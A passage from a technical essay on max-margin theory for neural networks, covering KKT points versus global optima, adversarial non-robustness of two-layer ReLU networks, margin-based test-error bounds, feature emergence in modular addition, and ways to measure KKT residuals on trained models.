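The KKT conditions can also imply that small changes to the input flip a network's predictions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks with nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d. If both classes make up a sizeable share of the N examples, then at every KKT point there is a single vector of length about √(d/N) that flips the prediction on every support vector when it is added to inputs from one class and subtracted from inputs from the other. Yet other networks fit the same data and keep their predictions under changes of a length proportional to √d.

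The comparison is easy to calculate when the inputs are exactly orthogonal. The table compares three networks that fit 100 such examples, each of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, with 50 in each class.

| Network | Normalised margin | Shortest change that brings an output to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class, no biases | 3.54 | 10 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 0.50 | 14 |
| One neuron per example, with a bias that switches it on halfway to the example | 0.005 | 50 |

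The network with one neuron per class is the global optimum among networks without biases. Its positive neuron points along the sum of the 50 positive examples, and its negative neuron along the sum of the 50 negative ones. Subtracting 1/100 of each positive example from an input and adding 1/100 of each negative one makes the two neurons' outputs cancel. These 100 pieces are orthogonal and each has length 1, so the total change has length only 10.

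The network with one neuron per example and no biases is a KKT point with a seventh of the best margin, yet fooling it takes a slightly larger change to the input. The most robust network in the table has by far the smallest normalised margin, because its large biases add to the norm. A large margin in parameter space therefore does not mean that the decision boundary is far from the training examples, and reaching the global optimum would not make these networks robust.

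*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result to data that form clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, with a bound that depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of examples. Gradient flow on such data leads to networks that classify new examples well but are vulnerable to small changes to their inputs. But *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* cites a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if the networks use a polynomial version of the ReLU.

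### Bounds on the test error

Margins first attracted attention because they can bound the error on new data. Suppose that a linear classifier with weights of length 1 has a margin of at least γ on N random training examples, whose inputs have length at most R. A standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its test error is at most

2R/(γ√N) + √(log(1/δ)/(2N))

for any γ fixed in advance. Two-layer ReLU networks obey a similar bound with their normalised margin in place of γ, up to a constant factor.

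We can put a trained network's measured margin into such a bound whether or not that margin is optimal. The global optimum matters if we want to predict the test error before training from the largest margin that the data allow. For example, Wei and colleagues construct data that a network at the global minimum of its penalised loss can learn from far fewer examples than a kernel method needs. That guarantee no longer applies if training ends at a worse KKT point. For the inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), a network that uses one neuron for both has a margin 50 times smaller than the largest possible margin. Since the bound's main term depends on γ√N, this network would need 2,500 times as many examples for that term to have the same value.

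Even at the global optimum, the bounds may be too loose to be useful. Vardi notes that it is unclear how tight the known bounds for networks are and whether they could explain good performance at realistic sample sizes. For linear classifiers, the direction converges slowly, but Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that, long before it converges, gradient descent achieves a large enough margin on enough of the examples to avoid overfitting.

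### Predicting which features a network learns

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) uses the maximum margin to predict how a network works internally. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer and squared activations that adds two numbers modulo a prime p. The paper proves that in every sufficiently wide maximum-margin network, each neuron's weights form cosine waves of a single frequency, and that all (p − 1)/2 frequencies occur. The margin is defined using a norm that adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors.

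The KKT conditions alone do not imply the second half of this prediction, because a network with only one frequency can also satisfy them. If all pairs of inputs have equal multipliers, the total gradient for a neuron with a given frequency contains only that frequency. Neurons with zero weights have zero gradient because the output is of degree 3 in the weights, so the first-order conditions hold without the missing frequencies.

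Such a network has a tiny margin. For p = 71, its score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the closest wrong answer by only 1 − cos(2π/71) = 0.0039 times the height of the wave. Spreading the same norm over all 35 frequencies raises the gap to 1.01 times that height for every wrong answer, which is about 260 times as large.

In the paper's experiments with p = 71, training with a small penalty brought the margin close to the predicted maximum, and each neuron had a single frequency. This is unusually good evidence that training reached the global optimum, because the maximum is known exactly for this task. It does not show that training would reach the global optimum without the penalty, or on a task whose maximum nobody can calculate.

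A KKT point restricts the features in some networks. For a two-layer network with squared activations and one output, the equations of Shen and colleagues imply that the incoming weights of every active neuron are an eigenvector of the matrix Σ λ_n y_n x_n x_nᵀ. The equations do not determine which eigenvectors the network uses or what the multipliers are. *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (Cohen, Oz and Levi, 2024) compares a KKT prediction with a trained network of this type. The data come from two Gaussian classes with the same mean but different covariances, and the network reached 99.9% test accuracy. To get a prediction, the paper gives all examples equal multipliers, which the KKT conditions allow only if every example is a support vector.

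### In what sense a trained network is an SVM

The final weights of a trained network exactly solve an SVM problem on the tangent features at the end of training, so in that sense the network "is an SVM". But the description is misleading if it suggests that training found the best separator the network could represent.

Removing an example that is not a support vector leaves an SVM's solution unchanged, but the same is not always true of a network. The final weights remain a KKT point without that example, yet retraining without it may lead to a different solution. In the construction by Lyu and colleagues, the extra example H w* steers the neurons early in training but has a final multiplier of zero.

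The margin of a linear SVM is a distance in the input space, but the corresponding distance for a network is in the space of its final tangent features, where a small change to an input can cause a large shift.

### What can be measured on a real model

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, uses max-margin theory to make testable predictions, including that the normalised margin should keep rising after the training error reaches zero. A rising margin is consistent with the theory, but training may still be converging to a KKT point whose margin is well below the maximum. For this test, the margin has to be normalised using a norm that suits the optimiser.

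Diaz-Rodriguez also suggests checking whether the classifier aligns with the SVM solution for the last hidden layer's features. If the output is linear in the last layer's weights, every KKT point passes this test, because with the other layers fixed, those weights satisfy the KKT conditions of an ordinary SVM problem. Alignment is therefore a sign of convergence, but it doesn't show that the margin is globally optimal.

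To compute the KKT residual, we rescale the weights θ so that the smallest signed output is 1, then find the non-negative multipliers λ_n that bring Σ λ_n ∇q_n(θ) as close to θ as possible. The remaining distance and the sum Σ λ_n (q_n − 1) are the two errors to check, as for approximate KKT points. The distance alone is not enough for the linear classifier trained on 100 copies of (0.5, 1.5) and one copy of (1.5, 0.5). At t = one million, its weights are still 14° from the SVM direction, but the distance is zero because they are an exact non-negative combination of the two points. The second error is 0.13, so the classifier is not yet at a KKT point.

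For a linear classifier with zero distance, this second error also limits how far ½‖w‖² can exceed its minimum. Here ½‖w‖² is 0.35 and the minimum is 0.25. Networks have no such guarantee, since both errors are zero at the KKT point with the inactive neuron even though its margin is less than half the best possible.

**The largest gain.** For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, the gain G(w) from the test for global optimality can also bound how far a KKT point is from optimal. If no direction has a gain above G at the KKT point, the argument behind the test shows that no network of this type, however wide, has a normalised margin more than G times as large. In the example with the inactive neuron, the largest gain is 2.06, exactly the ratio of the best margin to the one training reached. In high dimensions it is hard to be sure that a search has found the largest gain, and missing it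 would make the network look closer to optimal than it is.

Runs from different random starts can learn the same neurons in a different order, so it makes more sense to compare their margins and predictions than their weights. The runs should have reached similar training losses, because their margins are still rising. If their limiting margins clearly differ, at least one run is converging to a KKT point that is not the global optimum.

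Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. In the three-layer diagonal network, about 30% of random starts lead to the worse coordinate, so ten runs would produce both outcomes about 97% of the time. The failure with the inactive neuron had a calculated chance of about 0.6% per run, so ten runs would miss it about 94% of the time. If every run ends at the same kind of suboptimal point, more runs will not reveal the problem.
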